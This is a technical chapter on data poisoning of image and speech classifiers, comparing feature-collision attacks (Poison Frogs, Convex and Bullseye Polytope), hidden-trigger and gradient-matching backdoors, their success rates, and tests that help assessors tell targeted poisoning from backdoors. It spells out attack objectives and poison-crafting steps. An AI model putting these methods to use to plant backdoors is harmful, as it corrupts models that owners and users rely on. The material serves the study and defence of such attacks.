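With the feature extractor frozen, the ensemble collision attack never exceeded 50 per cent success on any victim, while Convex Polytope came close to or exceeded 50 per cent on most of them. Zhu and colleagues summarise this as more than 50 per cent success with 1 per cent of the training set poisoned, but that is 1 per cent of the 500 fine-tuning images, not of the 48,000 images used to train the extractor.

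When the victim retrained every layer, Convex Polytope almost never worked using only the final features. Using features from several depths and 12 surrogates from four architectures, it succeeded more than 60 per cent of the time on victims with those architectures. It still failed on GoogLeNet, whose design differs most from the surrogates'.

Aghakhani and colleagues compared the two polytope attacks directly, averaging over the eight victims:

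| Victim's extractor | Poisons | Iterations | Convex Polytope | Bullseye Polytope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 5 | 800 | 37.25% | 42.5% |
| Frozen | 10 | 800 | 51.25%, 603 minutes | 57.75%, 7 minutes |
| Frozen | 5 | 4,000 | 1,002 minutes | 47 minutes |
| Retrained | 5 | 1,500 | 1,180 minutes | 18.25 points higher, 15 minutes |

Bullseye Polytope improves on Convex Polytope far more in speed than in success. Convex Polytope spends most of its time finding the weights, a step that takes longer with more poisons and that Bullseye Polytope skips. Convex Polytope's running time still limits what researchers test. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* left it out of experiments with thousands of attacks because each run took more than an hour on a recent graphics card, compared with about 100 seconds for Bullseye Polytope and 40 for a plain collision.

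A variant of Bullseye Polytope averages each poison's features over three random draws of dropout. With retrained victims, it beat Convex Polytope by 26.75 percentage points and took 98 minutes, but it did no better on GoogLeNet. With frozen extractors, its lead averaged 7.44 points over the search.

These results for frogs and ships are somewhat better than the average across classes. The three-draw variant succeeded 47.25 per cent of the time on that pair after 800 iterations, but 40.83 per cent across all 90 pairs of classes. The desired class made a large difference. Attacks towards "truck" succeeded in 209 of 360 trials, and attacks towards "airplane" in only 59.

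Most failures occurred because the fine-tuning set contained genuine images of the target's class close to the target, which kept the target, and sometimes a few of the poisons, in that class. Extra poisons helped by outnumbering these neighbours rather than by forming a better hull, since the Bullseye objective hardly fell when the attacker used more poisons. Raising the limit on pixel changes from 0.1 to 0.3 of the full brightness range barely changed the success rate, but lowering it to 0.03, or about 8 levels, reduced the rate to 33 per cent.

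The last result matters because poisons made at the original limit may not pass as clean. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, 2020) shows an extremely noisy Convex Polytope poison made from an airplane picture, and Aghakhani and colleagues acknowledge noticeable noise in their own poisons.

### What the attacker still has to know

These attacks work without access to the victim's weights, but in most of the experiments the attacker had the data used to train the victim's extractor. When Aghakhani and colleagues trained the surrogates on CIFAR-10 images that the victim's extractor had not been trained on, both attacks succeeded only 20 to 25 per cent of the time, and Bullseye Polytope had almost no advantage. When half of the training images were shared, its three-draw variant led by 8.56 points. The result without overlap is more relevant to an extractor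 trained on private data, although even those images came from the same collection as the victim's.

The number of surrogates also matters. In the benchmark by Schwarzschild and colleagues, with a single surrogate and a limit of 8 levels, Bullseye Polytope succeeded 85 per cent of the time on that surrogate network. When Aghakhani and colleagues tested the same poisons on a network with the same architecture but different weights, the rate fell to 10 per cent. *SAGE* reports 95 to 100 per cent on CIFAR-10 when the attacker knows the frozen extractor. An owner who builds on a public extractor therefore can't rely on the much lower rates for unknown networks.

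### Aiming at several photographs of one object

A camera rarely takes the same photograph twice, so an attack on one image may miss the next image of the same object. Aghakhani and colleagues extended Bullseye Polytope to this case by replacing the target's feature vector with the average over $N$ photographs $t_n$ of the object:

$$f^{(i)}(t) \;\longrightarrow\; \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} f^{(i)}(t_n) .$$

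The number of poisons stays at five. Even if the average lies in the hull on the victim's network, the proof covers only the average, not each photograph. Because the last layer's scores are linear, the score difference between two classes for the average is the mean of the differences for the individual photographs. If the average falls on the desired side, at least one photograph must too, but others may not.

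The test used photographs of 20 cars, taken every three to four degrees as each car turned through a full circle. The researchers kept the 14 cars that the networks classified correctly more than 90 per cent of the time and tried to make the networks classify them as frogs. They chose target photographs at equally spaced angles around each car and measured success on the remaining photographs.

With frozen extractors, poisons made from five photographs of the target had a success rate of 49.56 per cent on unseen angles, more than 16 points higher than poisons made from one. The single-photograph poisons still worked on roughly a third of the unseen angles, so an attack on one image can carry over to others of the same object. When the victim retrained every layer, using five photographs instead of one raised the three-draw variant's success rate by 12 points.

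The unseen photographs were fairly close to the targets. Five evenly spaced views are 72 degrees apart, so no test view was more than about 36 degrees from a target view. The test varied the viewing angle of the same car in a single dataset, with every image reduced to 32 by 32 pixels. It gives little indication of how well the attack would work with a new background, different weather or another camera.

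## Replacing the single target with a trigger

Targeted poisoning requires the attacker to know the target before training. A backdoor attack needs only a source class and a trigger, which the attacker can later add to any image of that class. In BadNets, Gu and colleagues pasted the trigger onto source images and labeled them as the desired class, so anyone who inspects the data can notice the trigger or the wrong label. Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash (2020), in *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks*, used feature collision to make poisons that look like ordinary images of the desired class and carry the correct label, and the trigger never appears in the training data.

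### One changed term

Let $s$ be a source image, $r$ a small square patch that serves as the trigger, and $m$ a mask that is 1 where the patch goes and 0 elsewhere. The patched source image is

$$\tilde{s} = s \odot (1 - m) + r \odot m ,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. The attacker starts from a base image $b$ of the desired class and moves it towards $\tilde{s}$ in feature space. Here is the objective beside the one that Shafahi and colleagues used:

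$$\text{Poison Frogs:} \quad \min_x \; \|f(x) - f(t)\|_2^2 + \beta\,\|x - b\|_2^2$$

$$\text{Hidden trigger:} \quad \min_x \; \|f(x) - f(\tilde{s})\|_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x - b\|_\infty < \epsilon$$

Saha and colleagues replace the features of the target, $f(t)$, with the features of a patched source image, $f(\tilde{s})$. They also use a limit instead of the penalty in the second term, as the pixel-limited variant of Poison Frogs had already done. They mostly set this limit, $\epsilon$, to 16 out of 255. In their notation, $t$ is the base image, not a target.

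With a frozen extractor, a perfect collision again makes the poison equivalent to a mislabelled image, here a patched source image labelled as the desired class. BadNets uses the same kind of image as its poison, so a perfect hidden-trigger attack would work exactly as well as BadNets, with clean labels and no visible patch in the poisons.

### Making the trigger work on unseen images

A poison that collides with one patched photograph may work only on that photograph, with the patch in the same place. To see why, suppose a linear last layer gives clean source images a score of −1 and clean images of the desired class a score of +1. The patch adds a feature of strength 1, and each source photograph has its own feature of strength 2 that appears nowhere in the clean training data. Both kinds of feature start with a weight of 0.

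A poison that collides with a patched photograph scores −1 but carries the label of the desired class. Suppose training makes the smallest change to the new weights (by the sum of squares) that raises every poison to +1. If the poisons collide with $k$ different photographs, the weight on the patch becomes $2k/(k+4)$. With one photograph this is 0.4, so an unseen source image with the patch scores −0.6 and keeps its correct class. With twelve photographs the weight is 1.5, so the unseen image scores +0.5 and is put in the desired class. Twelve poisons that all collide with the same photograph give the patch no more weight than one does, because training can still raise their scores through that photograph's own feature.

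The published algorithm therefore makes many poisons together. It starts with $K$ base images and repeats these steps:

1. Draw $K$ random source images and paste the patch on each at a random position.
2. Match each poison with one patched image that is close to it in feature space, using each patched image only once.
3. Move every poison one gradient step towards its match, then clip its pixels to the limit.

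Because the source images change at every step, a poison isn't fitted to the details of any one photograph or to one position of the patch. The one-to-one matching prevents the poisons from all being optimized toward the same few patched images. Saha and colleagues compare the procedure to *k*-means, a clustering method that also alternates between assigning points and moving centres. They used a fast greedy matching, which pairs each poison in turn with the nearest patched image still available, instead of computing the best overall assignment.

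### Results on pairs of classes

In the main experiment, the victim model classified images into two ImageNet classes. The experimenters drew ten random pairs of classes, such as mountain bikes and iPods, and made one class in each pair the source and the other the desired class. For each class they set aside 200 images for making poisons, 800 for training the victim model and 100 for testing. The patch was a random pattern of colours, 30 pixels wide, and covered 1.8 per cent of the area of a 224-pixel-wide image. Features came from the layer of AlexNet just before the class scores, and the experimenters trained only the last layer of the victim model.

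For each pair, the experimenters made 400 poisons and added the 100 with the lowest loss to the 800 clean images of the desired class. They describe this as about 12.5 per cent of the class. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* also counts the poisons in the total, which gives 11.1 per cent. Making 100 poisons took about five minutes on one graphics card.

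The backdoor was tested by pasting the patch at ten random positions on each of the 100 source test images. The table compares a model trained on clean data with the poisoned one. A successful attack lowers accuracy on patched source images but barely changes accuracy on clean images.

| Pairs of classes | Clean images: clean model, poisoned model | Patched source images: clean model, poisoned model |
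|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, random | 99.3%, 98.2% | 98.7%, 43.7% |
| ImageNet, hand-picked | 98.0%, 99.6% | 99.7%, 42.8% |
| ImageNet, two dog breeds | 96.2%, 94.4% | 94.7%, 41.9% |
| CIFAR-10, random | 100.0%, 97.1% | 99.3%, 18.2% |

With only two classes, every error on a patched source image counts as a success for the attacker, which gives an attack success rate of 56.3 per cent on random ImageNet pairs. The clean model classified 98.7 per cent of the same patched images correctly, so the patch causes few errors without the poisons. Results varied considerably, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. Clean accuracy appears to rise for the hand-picked pairs, which is odd, and the paper may have printed those two figures in the wrong order.

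The higher success rate on CIFAR-10 came from easier conditions. The experimenters added 800 poisons to 1,500 clean images of the desired class. The patch covered 6 per cent of the image and was always in the same corner.

They also ran BadNets on the random ImageNet pairs with the same numbers of poisons. These are the accuracies on patched source images, so lower figures mean a stronger attack:

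| Poisons | Hidden trigger | BadNets |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 60.5% | 55.5% |
| 100 | 43.7% | 42.4% |
| 200 | 30.0% | 27.0% |
| 400 | 21.4% | 22.3% |

The differences are small compared with the variation between pairs, as the equivalence predicts if the collisions are close. The attacker therefore gives up very little by hiding the trigger when the extractor is known and frozen.

The size of the patch mattered much more than the limit on pixel changes. Halving the limit to 8 raised accuracy on patched images only from 43.7 to 46.0 per cent, and doubling it to 32 lowered accuracy to 42.2 per cent. A patch 15 pixels wide left accuracy at 63.0 per cent, and one 60 pixels wide reduced it to 11.8 per cent. The largest patch covers 7 per cent of the image and may hide part of the object. The paper gives no clean-model accuracy for that size, so the poisons may not have caused all of these errors.

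### More classes and more sources

Saha and colleagues next trained a classifier on all 20 classes from the random pairs, using 400 poisons. When the attacker chose one source class, 69.3 per cent of its patched images received the desired label. When the patch had to work on images of every other class, the success rate fell to 30.7 per cent, still above the 5 per cent expected from random guessing. The researchers explain that patched images from many classes vary too much in feature space for a small set of poisons to represent them all.

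The choice of test therefore changes the result by more than half. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks* defines the attack success rate over triggered images from all classes except the desired one, so 30.7 per cent would be the relevant figure. An assessor should check which source classes a reported rate includes.

On a classifier for all 1,000 ImageNet classes, again with one source class, the attack succeeded 36 per cent of the time with 400 poisons and 63 per cent with 1,000. A set of 1,000 poisons is less than 0.1 per cent of the full training set, but it would make up more than 40 per cent of the desired class, because an ImageNet class has only about 1,300 images.

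### What happens when more layers are trained

In one experiment, the victim retrained all three fully connected layers of AlexNet from random weights, and the attacker matched features at the last convolutional layer, just below them. Accuracy on patched images was 64.6 per cent, compared with 50.4 per cent when a victim trained on the same kind of poisons but retrained only the last layer. The attack still worked on about a third of patched images.

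This result is weak evidence about end-to-end training, because the attacker placed the collision in a layer that stayed frozen. Anything trained on top of that layer receives nearly the same input from the poison and the patched image. If the owner retrains only the top few layers, the collision may survive, because an attacker can target a lower layer.

The hidden-trigger attack largely fails when every layer is trained. In *Sleeper Agent*, Souri, Fowl and colleagues (2021) trained three kinds of network from random weights on CIFAR-10, with 1 per cent of the data poisoned and the same pixel limit of 16. The hidden-trigger attack succeeded on 4.1 per cent of patched source images on average, while their own method, which matches gradients instead of features, reached 80.5 per cent. In the original hidden-trigger results, random and hand-picked ImageNet pairs gave nearly the same accuracy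 on patched images, which doesn't support Souri and colleagues' claim that the attack works only on hand-selected pairs of classes.

Clean-label backdoors can succeed against networks trained from scratch, even though collisions fail there. In *Checkerboard*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) added a faint, fixed checkerboard pattern to 20 CIFAR-10 images and reached 95.7 per cent success on a network trained from scratch, without using collisions.

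### The test against spectral signatures

The spectral signatures defence removes the training examples whose features stand out most along the main direction of variation within a class. Saha and colleagues gave it an advantage by specifying which class contained the poisons. For each of the ten ImageNet pairs, it removed 135 of the 900 images in that class.

The defence found none of the 100 poisons in eight pairs, 8 in another and 55 in the last. Removing 135 images at random would have caught about 15 poisons per pair, so the defence did worse than chance in nine of the ten. The researchers attribute this to a lack of separation between the poisons and the clean images. That explanation is somewhat surprising, because a poison that fully collided with a patched source image should lie among the source class. The collisions may have been partial, or the poisons may have differed from the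 clean images in a direction that the defence did not examine.

### The repeat on vision transformers

AlexNet dates from 2012, and many newer image classifiers are vision transformers, which divide an image into small squares and learn how the squares relate to each other. In *Backdoor Attacks on Vision Transformers*, Subramanya, Saha and colleagues (2022) repeated the attack on three vision transformers and three convolutional networks. The original paper's three authors were among them, so this is not an independent replication.

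The experimenters used the same ten pairs of classes and the same patch size, but the victims classified all 1,000 ImageNet classes. For each pair they added 600 poisons, or 0.05 per cent of the training set, and trained only the final layer. They also tested a defence that finds the part of each test image that most influences the prediction, covers it with a black square and classifies the image again.

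| Network | Attack success | Attack success with blocking | Accuracy on clean images, without and with blocking |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 (convolutional) | 55.0% | 49.0% | 71.6%, 59.0% |
| ResNet-18 (convolutional) | 41.8% | 42.6% | 66.7%, 55.4% |
| ResNet-50 (convolutional) | 34.8% | 37.2% | 73.9%, 63.5% |
| ViT-Base (transformer) | 61.4% | 16.4% | 79.0%, 76.9% |
| PatchConv (transformer) | 38.4% | 14.4% | 80.3%, 76.0% |
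| CaiT (transformer) | 83.9% | 31.0% | 85.3%, 74.2% |

The attack works on transformers, but one of them, PatchConv, was harder to attack than two of the convolutional networks, so the results don't show that transformers are generally more vulnerable. Poisoning hardly changed overall accuracy on clean images, and models trained on clean data never gave the desired class for a patched source image. The success rate again depended heavily on the choice of classes, ranging on ViT-Base from 32 per cent for one pair to 84 per cent for another.

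Blocking helped only the transformers. Their most influential region usually overlapped the patch, even though the patch had never appeared in training. The defence roughly doubles the time needed to classify an image and works best when the owner knows the size of the trigger. It cannot help against targeted poisoning, because an unmodified target has no patch to cover.

### The same principle in speech

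*DRL-CLBA* (Huang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to classifiers that recognise spoken commands, speakers or emotions. Instead of adding a patch, the attacker uses a neural network to hide a short trigger sound in each source recording, so the change differs between recordings. The features of these altered recordings serve as anchors, as $f(\tilde{s})$ does for images. The attacker then alters recordings of the desired class so that their features move closer to the anchors, without changing their labels.

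The main novelty is the search. Instead of following the gradient for each poison separately, the attacker trains a second network by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error guided by a numerical reward. This network proposes a series of small changes to a recording. If $x$ is the recording after a change, $b$ the original, $h^*$ the anchor and $y$ the desired class, the reward is

$$-\lambda_1 \|f(x) - h^*\|_2 - \lambda_2 \|x - b\|_2 + \lambda_3 \, \mathbb{1}[\text{the model assigns } x \text{ to } y] .$$

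The first two terms match those of Poison Frogs, except that their sign is reversed and they are not squared. The third term adds a bonus when the model still assigns the poison to its labelled class. This bonus works against a perfect collision, since a clean model would normally assign the anchor to the source class. Yet removing it lowered the success rate by 5 to 13 percentage points, depending on the network. Removing the penalty on the size of the change raised the success rate by at most about one point and lowered accuracy on clean recordings by 2.7 to 4.5 points.

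At a poisoning rate of 0.8 per cent, the attack's success rate, averaged over four networks per dataset, ranged from 77 to 90 per cent across seven datasets and was lowest on the two emotion datasets. When the attacker made the poisons on one network and the victim used another, the success rate on spoken commands was still 77 to 84 per cent.

Reinforcement learning accounts for only part of this. With 100 steps per poison, the new method reached 83 per cent, while an earlier attack that combines a hidden trigger with ordinary gradient-based collisions reached 78 per cent. With 40 steps, the new method reached 47 per cent and another gradient-based attack reached 56 per cent.

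Huang and colleagues describe the victim's training as updating all the model's parameters, and the image attack almost always failed in that setting. The speech experiments used different data, networks and triggers, so we can't tell from them why collisions seem to survive better in speech. The attacker also has to pass every recording through the hiding network before the classifier receives it, which is possible for uploaded files but much harder for someone speaking into a microphone.

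### What the attacker gains and gives up

In the ImageNet experiments, 200 photographs of the source class were enough to build a backdoor that worked on unseen photographs from that class. The attacker could decide after training which images to patch and when. However, the attack works only on photographs the attacker can alter.

The backdoor also needs more poisons and is less reliable. One poison was enough for every target in the dog-and-fish experiment, while 100 hidden-trigger poisons worked on 56 per cent of patched images. The experiments used different networks, so the two results can't be compared exactly. Still, the backdoor should be harder to achieve, because a single target has one feature vector for a poison to match, while patched source images have many.

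The larger number of poisons makes the attack easier for the owner to notice. One extra image among 900 is easy to miss, but 100 extra images of the same class are more suspicious if they all come from one contributor.

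## Deciding whether an attack is targeted poisoning or a backdoor

Saha and colleagues turned Poison Frogs, a targeted poisoning attack, into a backdoor attack mainly by replacing one photograph with a changing set of patched ones. Although the two kinds of attack are this similar, the difference matters to someone investigating a misclassified input, because it affects whether to search that input for a trigger and how many other inputs may be at risk.

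### One objective for both

*SAGE* describes both attacks with a single definition. The attacker picks a set $T$ of test inputs and wants the trained model to put them all in the desired class $d$, while behaving normally on everything else. If $\theta^*(X_p)$ again stands for the weights after training on the poisons $X_p$, the attacker's problem is

$$\min_{X_p} \; \frac{1}{|T|} \sum_{x \in T} \mathcal{L}\big(F(x;\, \theta^*(X_p)),\, d\big).$$

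MetaPoison approximates this problem when $T$ contains one unaltered photograph. $T$ can also contain several photographs of one object, as in the multi-image version of Bullseye Polytope. In a backdoor attack, $T$ contains every source image with the trigger on it. Nobody can list all of these images, so the attacker works with a sample.

The shared definition is useful to anyone who cleans training data. The *SAGE* experiments applied the same cleaning procedure, which needs no information about $T$, to three targeted attacks and four backdoor attacks.

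Shafahi and colleagues seem to support the same view when they mention their target's "backdoor" into the desired class. But they also criticise earlier backdoor attacks for requiring altered test inputs, so the word describes what happens to the target's prediction and doesn't classify their attack.

The formula also doesn't show that a backdoor is harder to achieve than an attack on a single target. A single target has only one feature vector, while a trigger has to work on unseen images. The multi-image attack falls in between, because it has to work from new angles but only on one object.

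### How the definitions separate them

In the current edition of its widely used taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) defines targeted poisoning as poisoning that changes the prediction on a small number of chosen samples. A backdoor poisoning attack instead makes the model give a response chosen by the attacker to "inputs that follow a particular backdoor pattern". According to NIST, backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that require the attacker to control both training and test data.

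The main text of the taxonomy adds that the attacker puts the pattern on the poisons as well as on the test inputs. The hidden-trigger attack does not fit this description, because its poisons never contain the patch, but it fits the glossary definition, which mentions only the inputs that the model responds to. An assessor should use the glossary definition, since the main-text description would rule out a backdoor whenever the training images contain no visible trigger.

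*Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also represents every poison as an image with a trigger applied. Yet it lists "clean-label / feature-collision" as one of two labelling strategies for backdoors. NIST instead puts Poison Frogs under targeted poisoning, and Goldblum and colleagues put it under attacks that modify only the training data. The survey's category combines two separate properties, whether the label is correct and how the poison is made. An attacker can use correct labels without feature collision, and vice versa.

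Counting the affected inputs does not settle the matter either. NIST includes under targeted poisoning an attack on a whole subpopulation, such as all inputs that share certain features or belong to one cluster in feature space. Such an attack may affect thousands of inputs, none of which the attacker alters. Whether the attacker alters the test input is therefore a better dividing line than the size of $T$:

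| Attack | Inputs in $T$ | Does the attacker alter them? |
|---|---|---|
| Poison Frogs | One photograph | No |
| Bullseye Polytope, several photographs | Photographs of one object, including new angles | No |
| Subpopulation poisoning | Every member of a subgroup | No |
| Hidden trigger, one source class | Any image of that class with the patch | Yes |
| Hidden trigger, all source classes | Any image with the patch | Yes |

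The distinction also changes what a success rate means. If a backdoor succeeds 60 per cent of the time, the attacker can expect one poisoned model to misclassify 60 of 100 triggered images. For a targeted attack, the same figure usually means that 60 of 100 separate attacks worked, each on its own target.

An auditor who suspects a backdoor can search for its trigger. Neural Cleanse looks for a small pattern that makes the model assign images from other classes to one class. STRIP blends each incoming image with others and rejects it if the prediction stays unusually stable, which suggests that a trigger is controlling the prediction. In targeted poisoning, an unaltered target contains no trigger for either method to detect.

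Even when a trigger exists, these searches can miss it. Souri and colleagues tested Neural Cleanse and STRIP on Sleeper Agent, their gradient-matching backdoor attack. Neural Cleanse did not flag the backdoored class in any trial, and STRIP only reduced the attack's success rate from 85 to 63 per cent. A clean-looking dataset does not rule out a backdoor either, because attackers can also plant one through the training code or the model's weights, according to NIST.

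### Backdoors without collisions

Feature collision can produce both kinds of attack, but so can gradient matching. In Witches' Brew, the attacker matches the gradient of a single mislabelled target. Souri and colleagues replace it with an average over $K$ patched source images $\tilde{s}_k$:

$$g_T = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}\big(F(\tilde{s}_k, \theta),\, d\big).$$

The rest of the objective stays the same, so moving from a target to a trigger changes $T$ in the same way that Saha and colleagues changed it, but without using a collision.

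That change alone gave a fairly weak attack. With 500 poisons on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-18 trained from random weights, it succeeded 19 per cent of the time with the patch in a fixed corner and 34 per cent with random positions. Choosing base images with large training gradients raised this to 63 per cent. The rate reached 85 per cent when the experimenters also retrained the surrogate on the poisoned data four times during the search, so that the poisons would suit a network that had already learned from them. A backdoor made using one ResNet-18 as the surrogate worked only about 30 per cent of the time on other architectures. Using a group of surrogates that didn't include the victim's architecture raised this to 54 per cent.

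Souri and colleagues also took poisons from all ten classes instead of only the desired one. The attack succeeded 42 per cent of the time with 500 poisons and 67 per cent with 1,500. Collisions can't easily explain this. If an image of a truck labelled "truck" collided with a patched dog, it would teach the last layer to call the patched dog a truck, even if the attacker wanted "cat". Some of the poisons came from the desired class, perhaps 50 of the 500 if they were spread evenly across the classes. In another test, 50 poisons from the desired class succeeded only 25 per cent of the time, so the other classes probably contributed.

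Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, first tried putting a visible trigger on correctly labelled images of the desired class. This barely worked, and even at 25 per cent poisoning, only one class exceeded a success rate of 50 per cent. They explain that the model can recognise these images by their ordinary features, so it is unlikely to learn the trigger.

The solution was to make the images harder for a model to recognise before adding the trigger. One method uses an image generator to blend each image slightly towards another class. The other changes the pixels, within a limit, to maximise the loss of a separately trained model. In both cases a person should still see the labelled object.

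Lowering a poison image's score before adding the trigger helps the model learn the trigger. Suppose a linear last layer scores images of the desired class +1 and source images −1, and training raises the score of any poison below +1 to +1. The trigger adds a feature of strength 1 whose weight starts at 0. An ordinary image of the desired class still scores +1 with the trigger, so training changes nothing. If the attacker first lowers the image's score to −1 and only the trigger's weight can change, training raises that weight to 2. A source image with the trigger then scores $-1 + 2 = +1$, and the model assigns it to the desired class.

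The altered image may end up near another class in feature space, but the attacker does not aim for the features of any particular image. Turner and colleagues also wrote that clean-label attacks on chosen test inputs could not be applied directly to backdoors. The hidden-trigger attack is a backdoor attack adapted from one of them.

Souri and colleagues later tested Turner and colleagues' method on networks trained from scratch, and it succeeded less than 4 per cent of the time. However, Souri's group had made the trigger fainter to keep every pixel change within 16 levels, a limit the original attack did not have. The result is therefore weak evidence of how well the version with a visible trigger works.

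*Narcissus* (2022) optimises the trigger itself on a surrogate model. The attacker needs examples only of the desired class and changes 0.05 per cent of the training data or less. The paper reports success rates 30 to 64 times as high as those of earlier clean-label backdoors. Since no rate can exceed 100 per cent, the earlier attacks must have succeeded at most about 3 per cent of the time in those comparisons, so the large ratios are mostly due to those attacks failing when so little data is changed.

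Yang and colleagues found their checkerboard trigger by calculation, with no surrogate model at all. They wanted a fixed pattern that stands out from the natural variation between images. Lacking data from which to measure that variation, they assumed that neighbouring pixels usually have similar brightness. For a pattern whose value at pixel $i$ is $g_i$, between −1 and 1, the quantity to maximise then has the form

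$$\eta \sum_i g_i^2 \; + \sum_{\text{neighbours } i,j} w_{ij}\,(g_i - g_j)^2,$$

where $\eta$ and all the $w_{ij}$ are positive. The first sum is largest when every pixel is −1 or 1, and the second when all neighbours have opposite values. A checkerboard achieves both. Since the calculation involves no network, there are no features in which to build a collision.

The 20 poisons that were enough on CIFAR-10 changed each pixel by at most 10 levels. On IN-100, a dataset of larger photographs, the attack needed 520 poisons and a limit of 16 levels to exceed 83 per cent. Those 520 poisons are 0.4 per cent of the training set, but about 40 per cent of the desired class if the 100 classes are equally large.

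Yang and colleagues compare eleven clean-label backdoors and describe only the hidden-trigger attack as using feature collision. Collision is thus one way to make poisons for either a target or a trigger, so an investigator who finds it cannot tell from that alone which one the attacker intended.

### Collisions that appear during training

In Poison Frogs and the hidden-trigger attack, the attacker builds the collision before the victim trains, but training can also create one. Granziol (2026) examined this in *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off*, using attacks with wrong labels in which the attacker had built no collision. Granziol put a trigger on 1 per cent of the CIFAR-10 training images and labelled them as class 0.

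Triggered images of class 1 overlapped with clean images of class 1 in pixel space, but in the features just before the last layer, the triggered images had moved towards the average of class 0. The same happened to triggered images from the other eight classes, which all ended up in a compact region near class 0.

Granziol attributes this to neural collapse, the tendency of a network that fits its training data almost perfectly to cluster the features of each class around their average. A poison labelled as class 0 moves towards that class's average, and other images with the same trigger move with it.

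The accompanying theory uses kernel ridge regression, a simpler model that predicts from the similarity between examples. Suppose $m$ poisons with label $y$ lie at almost the same point, and a triggered input lies at distance $r$ from them. With an exponential measure of similarity, the poisons change the prediction on that input by approximately

$$\Delta f = e^{-r^2 / 2\ell^2} \cdot \frac{y\,m}{n\lambda + m},$$

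where $\ell$ is the distance over which similarity fades, $n$ the number of training examples and $\lambda$ the strength of regularisation. At $r = 0.1\ell$, the first factor is 0.995, so the poisons have almost their full effect. At $r = 2\ell$ it is 0.135. A backdoor of this kind works best when the poisons and the triggered input are near-clones.

This doesn't fully explain how the near-clones arise. Kernel ridge regression fixes the similarities before fitting any labels, whereas the plots show features a network has learned. The plots also reduce the features to two dimensions, and Granziol does not quantify how far the real clusters depart from the theory. The experiment used wrong labels, so it is not direct evidence about clean-label attacks.

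A misclassified input whose features lie close to the desired class in the trained model is weak evidence that the attacker used feature collision. Any network that confidently assigns an input to a class must give it features on that class's side of the decision boundary. MetaPoison's targets also moved towards the desired class during training, although their final features did not overlap with those of the poisons.

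A better test uses the feature extractor as it was before training on the suspect data. In its feature space, a collision poison still lies close to the target or to patched source images. If the victim trained from random weights, no earlier extractor exists, so the investigator has to use a surrogate, in which the collision may not appear.

### Triggers that nobody planted

A pattern that reliably changes predictions may not come from an attacker. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) point out that adding a tennis ball to a photograph can make an ImageNet classifier predict "tennis ball". They cite a similar finding for CIFAR-10, where adding antlers to other images makes a model more likely to predict "deer". In both cases, the model learned the association from unaltered training data.

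Khaddaj and colleagues planted a natural-looking trigger by pasting hats onto ImageNet cats without changing the labels. The trained model then became more likely to predict "cat" when a hat appeared on other images. Cats with hats could easily occur in an unpoisoned dataset too. They conclude that without assumptions about the data or the attack, nobody can distinguish a backdoor from a natural feature.

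NIST's definition of a trojan, a term it treats as interchangeable with a backdoor pattern, avoids this problem by requiring a malicious modification. The tennis ball doesn't qualify, because nobody modified anything. But this difference is in the model's history, so testing the model's predictions can't reveal it.

Detection methods therefore have to assume something. Some assume that poisons form a separate group in feature space, and others that the trigger is small. Khaddaj and colleagues propose to assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. For a feature $\phi$, such as "contains a red square", let $g_\phi(k)$ be the average model output on examples with that feature when exactly $k$ training examples have it. The feature's strength is

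$$s_\phi(k) = g_\phi(k+1) - g_\phi(k),$$

which measures how much one more such example changes the model. To illustrate the definition, they put a red square on 1 per cent of the CIFAR-10 training images, changed the labels of those images to one class, and trained 100,000 models on random halves of the data.

They defend the assumption by arguing that a natural feature stronger than the planted trigger would itself make a better trigger, so there would be no reason for a defence to single out the planted one. This argument makes sense for an owner who worries about any pattern an attacker could exploit. It is less helpful to an owner who wants to know whether a contributor tampered with the data. For example, if antlers were the strongest feature, the method would flag untampered photographs of deer.

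Hidden triggers cause another difficulty, because no training image has the feature "contains the patch" and there is nothing to count. The same is true of the feature "is the target photograph" in a targeted attack. An investigator could instead define the feature as closeness to patched images in feature space, which would include the poisons, but would already need to know the patch and have a suitable feature extractor.

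### Classifying an observed failure

The table lists what an assessor can observe. Most of these observations also have an innocent explanation, so the last column gives a test that helps tell the possibilities apart.

| Observation | Possible explanations | Useful test |
|---|---|---|
| One unaltered input fails, while similar inputs do not | Targeted poisoning or an ordinary error | Retrain several times with and without the suspect data |
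| Several unaltered photographs of one object fail | Targeted poisoning aimed at that object, or an ordinary error | Photograph similar objects under the same conditions, then retrain |
| A whole unaltered subgroup fails | Subpopulation poisoning or too little training data for the subgroup | Retrain without each contributor's data in turn |
| A pattern moves many images of one class into another | Backdoor with one source class, or a natural feature | Try the pattern on models trained without the suspect data |
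| A pattern moves images of most classes into one class | Backdoor with many source classes, or a natural feature | Try the pattern on models trained without the suspect data |
| An altered input also fails on models trained without the suspect data | Evasion or a natural feature | Look for the altered detail in honest images of the predicted class |

In a hypothetical case, a model trained partly on contributed images labels a photograph of an airplane "frog". The airplane has a yellow sticker on its tail. When investigators edit the sticker out, the model answers "airplane", which at first suggests a backdoor.

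They then paste the same sticker onto the tails of 100 other airplanes. The model labels two of these airplanes "frog" with the sticker and one without it. The sticker is therefore not a general trigger for airplanes. The target may be the whole photograph, sticker included, and removing the sticker may have changed the photograph's features just enough to restore the correct label.

One contributor supplied 50 pictures of frogs. The investigators train five models with these pictures and five without them, using different random seeds. Four of the five models trained with the pictures label the photograph "frog", but none of the models trained without them do. If the pictures had no effect, there would be only about a 2 per cent chance that all four errors fell in the first group. Targeted poisoning is now the best explanation. A backdoor would have been more likely if, say, 60 of the 100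 airplanes with stickers had been labelled "frog" and this effect had also disappeared without the contributor's pictures.

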